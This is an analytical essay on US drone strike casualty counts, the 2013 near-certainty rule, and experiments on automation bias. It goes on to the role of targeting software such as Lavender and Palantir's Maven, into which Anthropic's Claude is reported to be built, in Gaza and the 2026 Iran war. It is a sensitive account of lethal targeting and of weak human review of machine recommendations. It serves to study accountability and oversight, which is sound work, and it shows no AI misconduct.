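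John Brennan had some grounds for calling civilian deaths exceedingly rare if the government is right. But if the Bureau is right, the officials who reviewed the strikes afterwards either missed most of the mistakes or did not consider them mistakes.

### How outsiders counted the dead

Reporters could seldom enter Pakistan's tribal areas, so three organisations counted the deaths from strikes using news reports. *Our methodology* describes the most thorough count, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism ran from 2010 to 2020. The Bureau's journalists compared the credible reports of each strike and also used leaked documents, court papers and their own field investigations.

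When reports disagreed, the researchers recorded a minimum and a maximum. If one newspaper said five of the dead were civilians and the others called them militants, the researchers entered "0–5" civilians. They also entered a range when reports mentioned only "people" or "tribesmen". They kept no tally of militants, because the word has no accepted legal definition.

New America, a Washington think tank, and the Long War Journal, a website that follows militant groups, usually relied on fewer news stories. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that New America collects media reports of deaths, not data on the deaths themselves. In 2009 New America's researchers counted people as militants if the press called them militants and treated everyone else, including doubtful cases, as civilians. The Long War Journal (2009) described that method as the inverse of its own.

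If a missile killed ten people and newspapers reported four militants, two women and four "tribesmen", New America's 2009 method would count six civilians, the Long War Journal's two, and the Bureau's two to six. The counts differ only because the methods rest on different assumptions about the tribesmen. The Long War Journal recognized this and called its figure of 10 percent civilians a low-end estimate.

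In *Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (2012), Grut and Shah of Columbia Law School compared the three counts for strikes in Pakistan in 2011. They also went back to the news reports and made their own count.

| Count for Pakistan, 2011 | Civilians killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 68–157 | 473–669 |
| New America | 3–9, plus 32–66 "unknown" | 366–599 |
| Long War Journal | 30 | 435 |
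| Grut and Shah | 72–155 | 456–661 |

By 2012 New America had changed its method to count a civilian death only if more than one news outlet reported it. Grut and Shah object that several outlets often quote the same anonymous officials, while perhaps only one has spoken to a relative of the dead. The rule therefore favours the officials' version. Grut and Shah also found 52 dead civilians identified by name, more than either New America or the Long War Journal counted in total.

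The evidence that the other victims were militants is often thin. Anonymous officials were the only source for between 100 and 219 of the 330 to 575 militants reported killed that year. The officials were usually Pakistani, and critics of Pakistan's army suspected that it had a political interest in describing the dead as militants. Yet in March 2013 Pakistan's government told a United Nations investigator that drones had killed at least 400 civilians and probably another 200 non-combatants, according to The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People*.

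Reporters occasionally reached the villages. The Bureau's researchers concluded from interviews in 2011 and 2012 that 12 strikes had killed 57 civilians, and the Associated Press found 56 civilians and 138 militants among the dead of ten strikes. We can't apply these rates to the whole campaign, because the Bureau's researchers looked for strikes that might have killed civilians. Their work is more useful as a check on the first news reports, since they often found civilians among people the press had called only "tribesmen".

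All these counts are more likely to include bystanders than people targeted by mistake. If software picks out the wrong man and a missile kills him alone in his car, an official will probably call him a militant, and the press will repeat it. All three organisations may then leave him out of their civilian counts. A low civilian count is therefore weak evidence that the people on the target list belonged there.

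### The official figures of July 2016

On 1 July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published its own totals in *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). The summary covers 473 strikes between 20 January 2009 and the end of 2015, everywhere except Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It combines the CIA's strikes with the military's. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) appeared the same day with figures for the same period.

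| Count, 2009 to 2015 | Civilians or non-combatants killed | Per strike, assuming 473 strikes | Minimum total killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | 64–116 | 0.14–0.25 | 2,436 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 380–801 | 0.80–1.69 | 2,753 |

The Bureau's rate of deaths per strike may be too high, because outsiders counted more strikes than the government did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* (2016) gives a total of 528 strikes under Obama up to July 2016. Dividing the Bureau's deaths by 528 would lower the rate to between 0.72 and 1.52, still far above the official rate.

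Even the official rate is higher than Brennan implied. Chris Woods, who set up the Bureau's drone project, calculates it as about one non-combatant death for every seven strikes. United Nations data for Afghanistan in 2014 show one civilian death for every 11 international air strikes. Woods attributes part of the difference to the rules. Commanders in Afghanistan mostly banned attacks on buildings from 2008, whereas more than 60 percent of the CIA's strikes in Pakistan hit domestic buildings. If he is right, the greater danger to civilians in Pakistan came from where officials allowed attacks and had little to do with the type of aircraft.

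Some of the gap between the two counts surely arises because the government and outsiders classified the same people differently. ODNI suggests that the government may have had secret intelligence that a man belonged to an armed group, while outsiders counted him as a civilian. Its definition of a combatant is also broad, since it covers anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". The government therefore decided both whether a man was targetable before the strike and how to count him afterwards. ODNI says that, in doubtful cases, its range of non-combatant deaths includes people whom the evidence did not show to be combatants. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state who had read internal reports of insurgents killed, doubted that anyone could know who the dead were: "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks."

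In October 2011, Tariq Khan, a 16-year-old from North Waziristan, went to a meeting in Islamabad about drone strikes. Days later, missiles hit his car and killed him and his cousin. The Bureau lists him as a civilian victim. An anonymous US official acknowledged the CIA had carried out the strike but said the people in the car were militants, not children.

But labels alone do not explain the totals well. If both sides had counted the same deaths and disagreed only about who was a civilian, their totals would match. The Bureau's minimum counts exceed the government's by 317 total deaths and 316 civilian deaths. Without the civilians, the minimums are almost the same, at 2,373 for the Bureau and 2,372 for the government. A match this close must be partly luck, since the two sides may not have counted the same strikes and the Bureau's minimums come from conflicting reports. Still, it suggests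 that the government may have left many of these civilians out of its total instead of counting them as combatants.

The strongest evidence against the official maximum of 116 civilian deaths is the Bureau's list of 213 named civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama, as of July 2016. For the official maximum to be right, at least 97 of these people would have to have been combatants or still be alive, even if the strikes killed no other civilians in Pakistan and none in Yemen or Somalia.

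Woods makes a similar argument from two strikes. He says that at least 35 civilians died at Datta Khel in Pakistan in 2011 and 41 in a cruise missile attack in Yemen in 2009, and that these deaths alone exceed all those the government admitted. Their sum, 76, is above the official minimum but below the maximum, so the government's count could include them. If it does, the other 471 strikes killed at most 40 non-combatants by that count.

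Nobody outside the government can check its figures, because ODNI did not list the strikes or name the countries. An investigator could prove that 35 civilians died in a village and still not know whether the government had counted them as non-combatants, counted them as combatants, or missed them. A list of dates, places and deaths would show which strikes the two sides disagree about. The 2016 figures cannot be checked either, for the same reason. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reports 53 strikes and one non-combatant death. Purkiss (2017), a journalist at the Bureau, reports 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths.

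The government's count of civilian deaths is open to doubt, even though it has video, intercepted calls and informants that outsiders lack. In June 2011 Brennan said that drones had not caused "a single collateral death" in about a year. Reprieve, a legal charity that campaigns against the strikes, notes that the Bureau found at least 45 civilian deaths in that period, and that leaked CIA records listed at least one. CNA, an American research organisation, also concluded that the available data indicated more civilian casualties than official statements suggested.

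### Damadola and Datta Khel

On 13 January 2006 missiles destroyed houses in Damadola, a Pakistani village near the Afghan border. The CIA was trying to kill Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, after a report that he would attend a dinner there. He was not in the village. Local people counted about 18 dead, including women and children. Officials claimed that several foreign militants had died too, and news reports named one of them as Midhat Mursi, an al-Qaeda weapons expert. Mursi was still alive, and another strike killed him in 2008.

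As far as anyone outside the government knows, the CIA had the right name and the missiles hit the houses they were aimed at. The mistake came at the fix step of the targeting cycle, when officials had a report of where al-Zawahiri might be but evidently no reliable confirmation that he had arrived. At the target step, someone then decided that the chance of killing him justified the danger to everyone else in the houses, a judgement that would have been open to criticism even if he had been there.

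When the United States finally killed al-Zawahiri in Kabul in 2022, officials said they had watched him on his balcony for months and that nobody else died. Outsiders cannot confirm all of this, but if it is true, the main improvement was that people waited until they knew where he was. Woods cites a Reprieve study suggesting that, when they did not wait, strikes in Yemen and Pakistan killed as many as 1,147 unknown people in failed attempts to kill 41 named men.

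In the Datta Khel strike, the error came at a different stage. On 17 March 2011, elders held a jirga, an open-air meeting, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. A drone fired two missiles at them in quick succession, according to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. Grut and Shah conclude that a large number of civilians and some militants died.

This was reportedly a signature strike. If so, officials targeted the men for their apparent behavior, not as named individuals. The camera could show men gathering, and perhaps weapons, but not that they had come to discuss a mine. Watching for longer would not have helped much, because a jirga looks the same from the air whether it concerns minerals or an ambush. To learn the meeting's purpose, someone needed to ask in the district. Survivors later said that the elders had told the local army post about the meeting in advance.

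Reprieve mentions another explanation from later news reports, which said the CIA ordered the strike in retaliation for a dispute with Pakistan over a CIA contractor who had shot two people dead in Lahore. If so, the failure came at the target step, when officials let the dispute influence an approval. The claim is hard to test because it concerns the motives of people whose names we do not know.

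The same strike also shows how much one database entry can affect a year's civilian count. New America put many of the dead in its "unknown" category, citing only various officials. Grut and Shah found evidence from villagers, Pakistani politicians, the army's chief of staff and court papers, and they considered the identification of 24 civilians particularly strong. Those 24 exceed New America's civilian total for the whole year by at least 15.

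Software could have contributed to either failure, for instance by directing attention to a telephone, but nothing public suggests that it did.

### Whether a stricter rule saved lives

Obama announced the near-certainty standard in a speech in May 2013. If people control what drones do, such an instruction should change the results even when the aircraft stay the same. The journalist Owen Bennett-Jones reports figures from the Bureau for Pakistan that fit this expectation. Before the speech, 371 strikes killed between 416 and 953 civilians, or 1.1 to 2.6 per strike. The next 42 strikes killed between none and six, which is at most 0.14 per strike.

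This kind of comparison can't show whether the rule was the cause. In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tried to find out using regression discontinuity. They drew one trend line through the months before the rule took effect and another through the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at the changeover. Gradual improvements in cameras and intelligence would make the lines slope but shouldn't produce a sudden gap, so a gap suggests that something changed at that moment.

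They used the midpoint between the Bureau's minimum and maximum monthly figures for Pakistan. They dated the change to July 2011, almost two years before the speech, partly because their interviews with former officials suggested the government was applying the stricter standard by then. In their main estimate, the rule reduced civilian deaths by about 12 a month, or two per strike. The share of the dead who were not civilians rose by about 20 percentage points.

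Raman and colleagues found no similar gap in the number of strikes or combatants killed, so less bombing alone does not seem to explain the result. As a check, they also looked for a gap in the weather, which a White House rule could not affect, and found none.

The totals in their summary table also show a fall. They work out at 2.3 civilian deaths per strike before July 2011, 0.8 between then and the speech, and 0.1 afterwards. (The table adds up to 430 strikes, although the text gives 351.) The fall is large however the figures are read, but there are several reasons to doubt how much of it the rule explains.

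Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly by interviewing officials and partly by searching the casualty figures for the month when the trend changed most. They then measured the change at that month. Choosing a date partly because deaths fell then makes the method more likely to find a large fall.

The estimate is also statistically fragile. By the study's most cautious calculation, the reduction of 12 deaths a month has a p-value of 0.07. If the rule had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. When the window is widened from 22 months to up to four years on each side of the changeover, the estimated reduction shrinks to 8.5 deaths a month and the p-value rises to 0.14. Raman and colleagues also looked at individual strikes rather than monthly totals and found no significant gap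 at the changeover, even though officials were supposed to apply the rule to each strike.

The Datta Khel strike probably had a large effect on the result, because the method gives most weight to the months nearest the changeover and the strike took place only four months before it. Repeating the calculation without March 2011 would show how much the estimate depends on that one attack. Civilians also died in two operations in July 2012, a year after the rule is supposed to have taken effect.

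Other things were improving at the same time. War on the Rocks credits the near-certainty rule, but also better surveillance, more analysts and linguists, and wider use of the more capable Reaper, so the mix of aircraft changed along with the rule. Raman and colleagues describe precision improving as Obama took over from Bush, well before July 2011. They also acknowledge that militants may have changed their habits.

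These other changes matter most for the study's claim that the rule saved 320 civilians. Raman and colleagues assumed that each later strike would otherwise have killed as many civilians as an earlier Obama strike picked at random. Their estimate therefore counts every improvement after July 2011 as an effect of the rule, including the gradual ones that the trend lines were meant to separate out.

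They also say that the strikes eventually killed only their intended targets, but they measured the share of the dead whom the reports did not count as civilians. An unknown man counts as an intended target on this measure if an anonymous official called him a militant, even if nobody had intended to kill him.

The rule probably still saved some lives. Reported civilian deaths fell almost to zero, and requiring near certainty gives officials an obvious reason to call off a strike when a family is in the house. If it did, Kennedy and Rengger were wrong to say that drones "necessarily" remove the restraints on war, because officials tightened a restraint and fewer bystanders died while the aircraft remained unmanned.

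The defenders who say that people decide can cite this as evidence. But if officials could save civilians by adopting a stricter rule in 2011, they could have adopted it in 2004. The earlier deaths then look more like a result of what officials were willing to accept than an unavoidable consequence of a new weapon.

The evidence is weaker against the view that software makes much of the decision before anyone approves a strike. It suggests that people late in the process could stop an attack to spare bystanders. But officials could be nearly certain that no one except the target would die and still be wrong about the target, for example if a program had wrongly marked him as a courier. The rule also required near certainty about the target's identity, but it is hard to tell from the casualty counts whether officials achieved it.

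### After the public reporting stopped

Obama's executive order of July 2016 required the government to report its strikes and the resulting deaths every year, starting with 2016, according to the American Society of International Law. The government published figures for 2016, but the Trump administration issued none for 2017, and Trump revoked the requirement in March 2019. A separate law still required the Defense Department to report to Congress on civilians killed in its own operations, so the revocation mainly ended public reporting on the CIA's strikes.

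Outside monitoring changed in the same year. According to Airwars' *Bureau of Investigative Journalism*, the group, which tracks civilian harm, took over the Bureau's work on Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia and reassessed it by its own method. A difference between an old Bureau figure and a newer Airwars one may therefore reflect a change of method rather than a change in the strikes.

New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) lists 48 American drone strikes in Pakistan under Bush, 353 under Obama and 13 in Trump's first year, with none documented since mid-2018.

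In December 2025, the CIA used a drone to attack a dock on the Venezuelan coast that American officials linked to drug smuggling, according to news reports citing unnamed sources. It would be the agency's first known drone strike in Venezuela. Trump spoke publicly about an attack on a dock but would not say who had carried it out. The reports said that nobody was there at the time, in which case the strike would add nothing to a casualty count.

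Monitors have also recorded 21 reported strikes in Yemen between January 2025 and March 2026, far too few to include the military's declared bombing of the Houthi movement in spring 2025. Nobody has publicly established which agency carried them out, and without the annual report the CIA does not have to disclose even how many were its own.

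## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation still decide?

Casualty counts can't show how carefully anyone checked a target's name before a strike. Suppose a program identifies a man as a courier and recommends him as a target, and an official approves the recommendation, as she has approved nearly all the others that month. People who regard the drone as a tool will say that she decided, because she could have refused, while those who think decisions pass to software earlier in the process will say that the program decided and she gave formal approval. Wood and colleagues point out that even an official who makes the whole decision herself may lean towards the machine's answer because of how the screen presents it.

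A high approval rate alone proves little about whether a reviewer examines the files. The cases where the program is wrong are more informative. If she examines the files, she should reject a larger share of the wrong nominations than of the right ones. If she rejects both at the same rate, her review doesn't make the approved targets any more accurate.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

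*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should lead one to reject it. An officer commits an error of commission if he approves a strike on a farmer whom software has wrongly labelled a fighter, and an error of omission if he overlooks the farmer's children because the software did not flag them. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

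Relying on a machine and rejecting its output have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with the American Patriot air-defence system killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) blame the accidents partly on faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly on an established practice of relying on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*. The crew decided for themselves, so showing that a person made a decision isn't enough to show that it was a good one.

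A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that people stop looking for mistakes when they rarely see any.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

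Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They checked the wings and tail against a guide. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the advice was wrong about half the time. For their main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because people could check the answer themselves in those rounds.

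The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9 percent. The public did so in 143 of 1,592 rounds, or 9.0 percent. These totals include rounds in which the algorithm was right and so could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

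Even the adjusted figures may understate the algorithm's influence, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as good, wrong advice led the cadets to change roughly a tenth of their right answers and the public roughly a third. This is a rough estimate because the practice rounds had no time limit.

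Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets showed as much algorithm aversion as the public, rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, compared with 45.1 percent for the public. The cadets' figure may be weak evidence of distrust, however, because the analysis apparently included the rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the algorithm confirmed it would then count as having rejected good advice. The number of rounds suggests that these cases were included. Four of the nine experimental conditions had an AI adviser, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis used 516.

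The survey's description of the adviser affected the cadets more than the public. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in ordinary life. In the experiment, however, both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. An official may likewise rely on a program because it has passed its tests, without knowing whether the tests resembled the job she is using it for.

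Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped, but they say they cannot prove it because they did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. All attended an American academy that selects its students, 72 percent were men (against 43 percent of the public), and they took the survey three years later. They also scored higher on an index of AI background, but that index did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group people were in. A fair test would train a randomly chosen half of a class and run the experiment before training the other half.

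### Earlier experiments, and why people deferred more in some

The public group came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger experiment with 9,000 adults, published in a journal in 2024. Across all ten rounds, people changed their answers 23 percent of the time after hearing from an adviser. They did so more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

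The top of that curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much the algorithm influenced people, not how often it misled them. The West Point study improved on this by separating right advice from wrong and by testing future officers.

People deferred to the machine far more often in a simulated drone mission. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran the simulation with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online. To make participants take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, marked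 with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph was shown again without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinion was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. The students in the laboratory were initially right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their final accuracy was only 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. For the online group, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is below chance. Participants were slightly less likely to change their minds if they had first identified civilians, so persuading them to kill was somewhat harder than persuading them not to.

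Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and note that the robot had warned everyone that it could make mistakes. But the participants had little chance of finding out how bad it was, because they never learned which answers had been right. The robot disagreed with them in six trials out of 12, and two honest observers who are each right 72 percent of the time would disagree in about five. Participants who reversed their answer had been less sure of it initially, at about 49 on a scale of 100, against 66 for those who kept theirs. Asking a partner who seems competent is sensible when one is guessing, but the participants could not tell from the task whether the robot was competent. Officials who counted every dead man as a militant by default would likewise never learn which recommendations had been wrong.

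The two tasks also differed in what people could check. At West Point they could see the aircraft on the screen beside a guide, whereas in the drone simulation the symbol had disappeared and they had to rely on memory. This probably explains part of the gap between the results, though the experiments differed in too many ways to say how much. If so, a reviewer's independence depends heavily on having her own evidence.

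People defer to human advisers too. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a hypothetical wartime choice between the lives of soldiers and of civilians. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer again when the assistant gave the opposite advice. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, the result is a reason to compare an official who follows software with one who follows her analysts, rather than with one whom nobody influences.

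In the largest military experiment, participants trusted the machine too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, its 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many bystanders. Explanations of the recommendations made them less averse and, in the researchers' view, more thoughtful. This is evidence against the belief that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It doesn't show that they would catch its mistakes, because someone who distrusts every recommendation will also reject the good ones. Explanations that increase trust are an improvement only if they increase it more for right recommendations than for wrong ones.

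### How much a weak review changes

Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 20 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. On average she rejects 2 wrong recommendations and 4.5 right ones, and approves the other 93.5, of which 8 are wrong. Her review therefore lowers the error rate among approved targets from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent (8 divided by 93.5).

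She has overruled the machine six or seven times, so she could truthfully say that she does not rubber-stamp its proposals. She has also saved two people from a mistaken strike. But the program still determines who is counted as a militant in nearly every case, including eight that it gets wrong.

The table shows what other reviewers would achieve with the same 100 recommendations.

| Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Total rejected | Wrong targets approved | Error rate among approved |
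|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 6.5 | 8 | 8.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 20 | 8 | 10% |
| 55% | 5% | 10 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 91% | 5% | 13.6 | 0.9 | 1% |

To halve the error rate, the reviewer has to catch 55 percent of the wrong recommendations while rejecting only 5 percent of the right ones. To bring it down to 1 percent, she has to catch about 91 percent. No natural threshold marks where review starts to count, but a reviewer who catches most of the errors clearly contributes something the program does not.

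Suppose 10 percent of a machine's recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 20 percent of the correct recommendations and 20 percent of the wrong ones leaves the error rate among those she approves at 10 percent, as she would by drawing lots. Another reviewer could reject half as many and halve the error rate. The first reviewer does decide in one sense, since a man lives if she rejects his file. But she hasn't determined whether he is a militant, because she is equally likely to approve the file whether he is one or not.

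The number of recommendations also matters. Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes the effect of such software on how people respond to recommendations from its effect on the scale and speed of attacks. If the program made 1,000 recommendations with the same share of errors, and the reviewer still caught 20 percent of the errors, she would approve 80 wrong targets instead of 8, even though her judgement was no worse.

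### How far the experiments apply to real strikes

None of these experiments put anyone's life at risk. Many of the participants were students, and even the Israeli personnel were judging invented strikes. A CIA official may take more care when the target is real, or less care after approving similar files for years. She may also have weeks to decide, while the cadets had seconds. She works with lawyers and analysts who can object. No outside researcher has tested the people who approve covert strikes.

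The experiments probably made deference look rarer than it would be in practice, because in both the aircraft task and the drone simulation, people gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. A reviewer who opens a file and sees "courier" at the top never forms her own first impression. The machine in the experiments was also wrong about half the time. Mistakes would be rarer in any program that an agency kept using, and it is harder to stay alert for rare mistakes.

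Some research comes closer to real conditions. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that put participants in realistic simulations and recorded whether they chose to shoot, instead of relying on surveys alone. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, questioned officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much nearer to high command than cadets, but he studied their attitudes, not how well they caught errors. Evidence from professionals doing their own jobs comes from outside the armed forces. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations but then drifted back toward their earlier habits, so deference to software can also fade with time.

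### Records that would show a real review

The most useful measure of an agency's reviewers is the share of wrong recommendations they catch. The agency cannot calculate this from ordinary files, because nobody knows which of those are wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software testing, suggests planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. A targeting supervisor could slip in the file of a man the agency knows to be a journalist, and withdraw it before it reached anyone who could order a strike. If a reviewer stopped 4 of 20 planted files, her estimated catch rate would be 20 percent, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent.

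The rejection rate means little by itself, because a reviewer could be rejecting files at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about supervision of AI in general, and recommends recording the reasons for rejections and examining individual cases. It would therefore also help to have a second team recheck a sample of rejected files to see how many were sound. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats a reviewer as not reviewing if she never overrules a machine that is known to make errors. That is too harsh for a short run of cases. If 1 percent of recommendations are wrong, there is about a 60 percent chance that a batch of 50 contains no errors. After several hundred approvals without a rejection, it would be hard to argue that she was reviewing the files.

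Time per review is easier to record, and it should be compared with the time a competent person needs to check the evidence. Disputed press reports about the Israeli system Lavender put the review time at 20 seconds per file. At that rate, one person could review 100 files in 33 minutes. At an hour each, the same files would keep 12 or 13 people busy for a working day. An agency that employs two reviewers for 100 names a day limits how carefully they can check each one.

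Even a long review may not test the recommendation if the reviewer only rereads the program's summary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies, such as making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of approvals. Recording the first judgement also provides evidence of what changed a reviewer's mind, for example if an official wrote "not enough to say" and then approved the strike after seeing a high score.

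Someone should also check what happened after a reviewer rejected a recommendation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but no longer provide it, and asks whether reviewers could change outcomes. If a superior reverses every rejection, or passes over the people who make them for promotion, even reviewers who are excellent at spotting errors may not be deciding anything.

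The CIA has not published review times, rejection rates or the results of tests using planted files. Brennan said that officials had often turned down proposed targets, but he did not say how many were proposed or how many of the rejections were justified. An inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee could ask for these figures without making any target's name public.

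## Targeting software in Gaza and in the 2026 Iran war

Outsiders know little about how the CIA's reviewers work, but soldiers and officials have talked to reporters about two military campaigns in which software helped choose targets: Israel's war in Gaza and the American war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The attacks discussed here did not depend on drones, so it is easier to see what the software contributed.

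### Lavender

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, alleged that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to list suspected fighters in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in the territory from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could changing phones every few months. Early in the war the program listed as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the military checked a few hundred names, found about 10 percent of them wrong, and then let staff treat the list much like an order. After that, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

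On those figures, about 3,700 people on the list were not fighters. An extra minute per name would not have helped much, because the check only established whether the target was a man. The officers said the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone exposed a mistake, but a man whom the program had marked wrongly would pass. If the officers described the practice correctly, Lavender determined who counted as a fighter, while people set the minimum score and the number of bystanders an attack could kill. The officers said that number was 15 or 20 for a junior fighter.

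The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts may describe the same software, since a program that cross-checks sources can also produce a score. They disagree about whether analysts looked at anything besides the software's output, and the military has not published the records that could settle this.

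In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The report supports what the officers said about bystanders, but it does not confirm the 20-second reviews. The experiment in which 2,015 Israeli personnel distrusted a replica targeting system is evidence against such quick reviews, though its participants were not working through thousands of names in the first weeks of a war.

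### What the Maven Smart System does

The American system is better documented. Palantir Technologies, a data analytics company, built the Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes what it does, roughly in this order:

1. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in a single display.
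2. It classifies what the data show and identifies possible targets.
3. It ranks the targets by importance.
4. It recommends a weapon for each one.
5. It drafts plans for the strikes, along with a legal justification for each.

According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Maven lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program instead of using several, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. People still approve the target and give the order to fire. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, said that humans had the final authority over what to attack and when. This is roughly level five on the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, where the computer's suggestion needs a person's approval.

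Accounts differ on how much of this work is done by Claude, Anthropic's language model, which runs inside Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets and drafts the legal justifications. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that it did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Ranking targets more obviously affects who is killed first, but a summary that omits a doubt about a target could matter just as much.

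Maven has also been less accurate than human analysts. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. The software may well have improved since then, and a less accurate program can still be useful if it searches pictures that nobody would otherwise have time to look at.

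An early case shows both the use and the danger of such a search. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a labourer called Barakat. He said that they were driving home from an olive press, but the military rejected his claim.

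In Barisha the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander had to judge who was in it. He would not have faced that judgment if the software had not flagged the vehicle. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. This one attack doesn't show that Maven made targeting less accurate either, since the commander might have made the same mistake if a human observer had spotted the vehicle.

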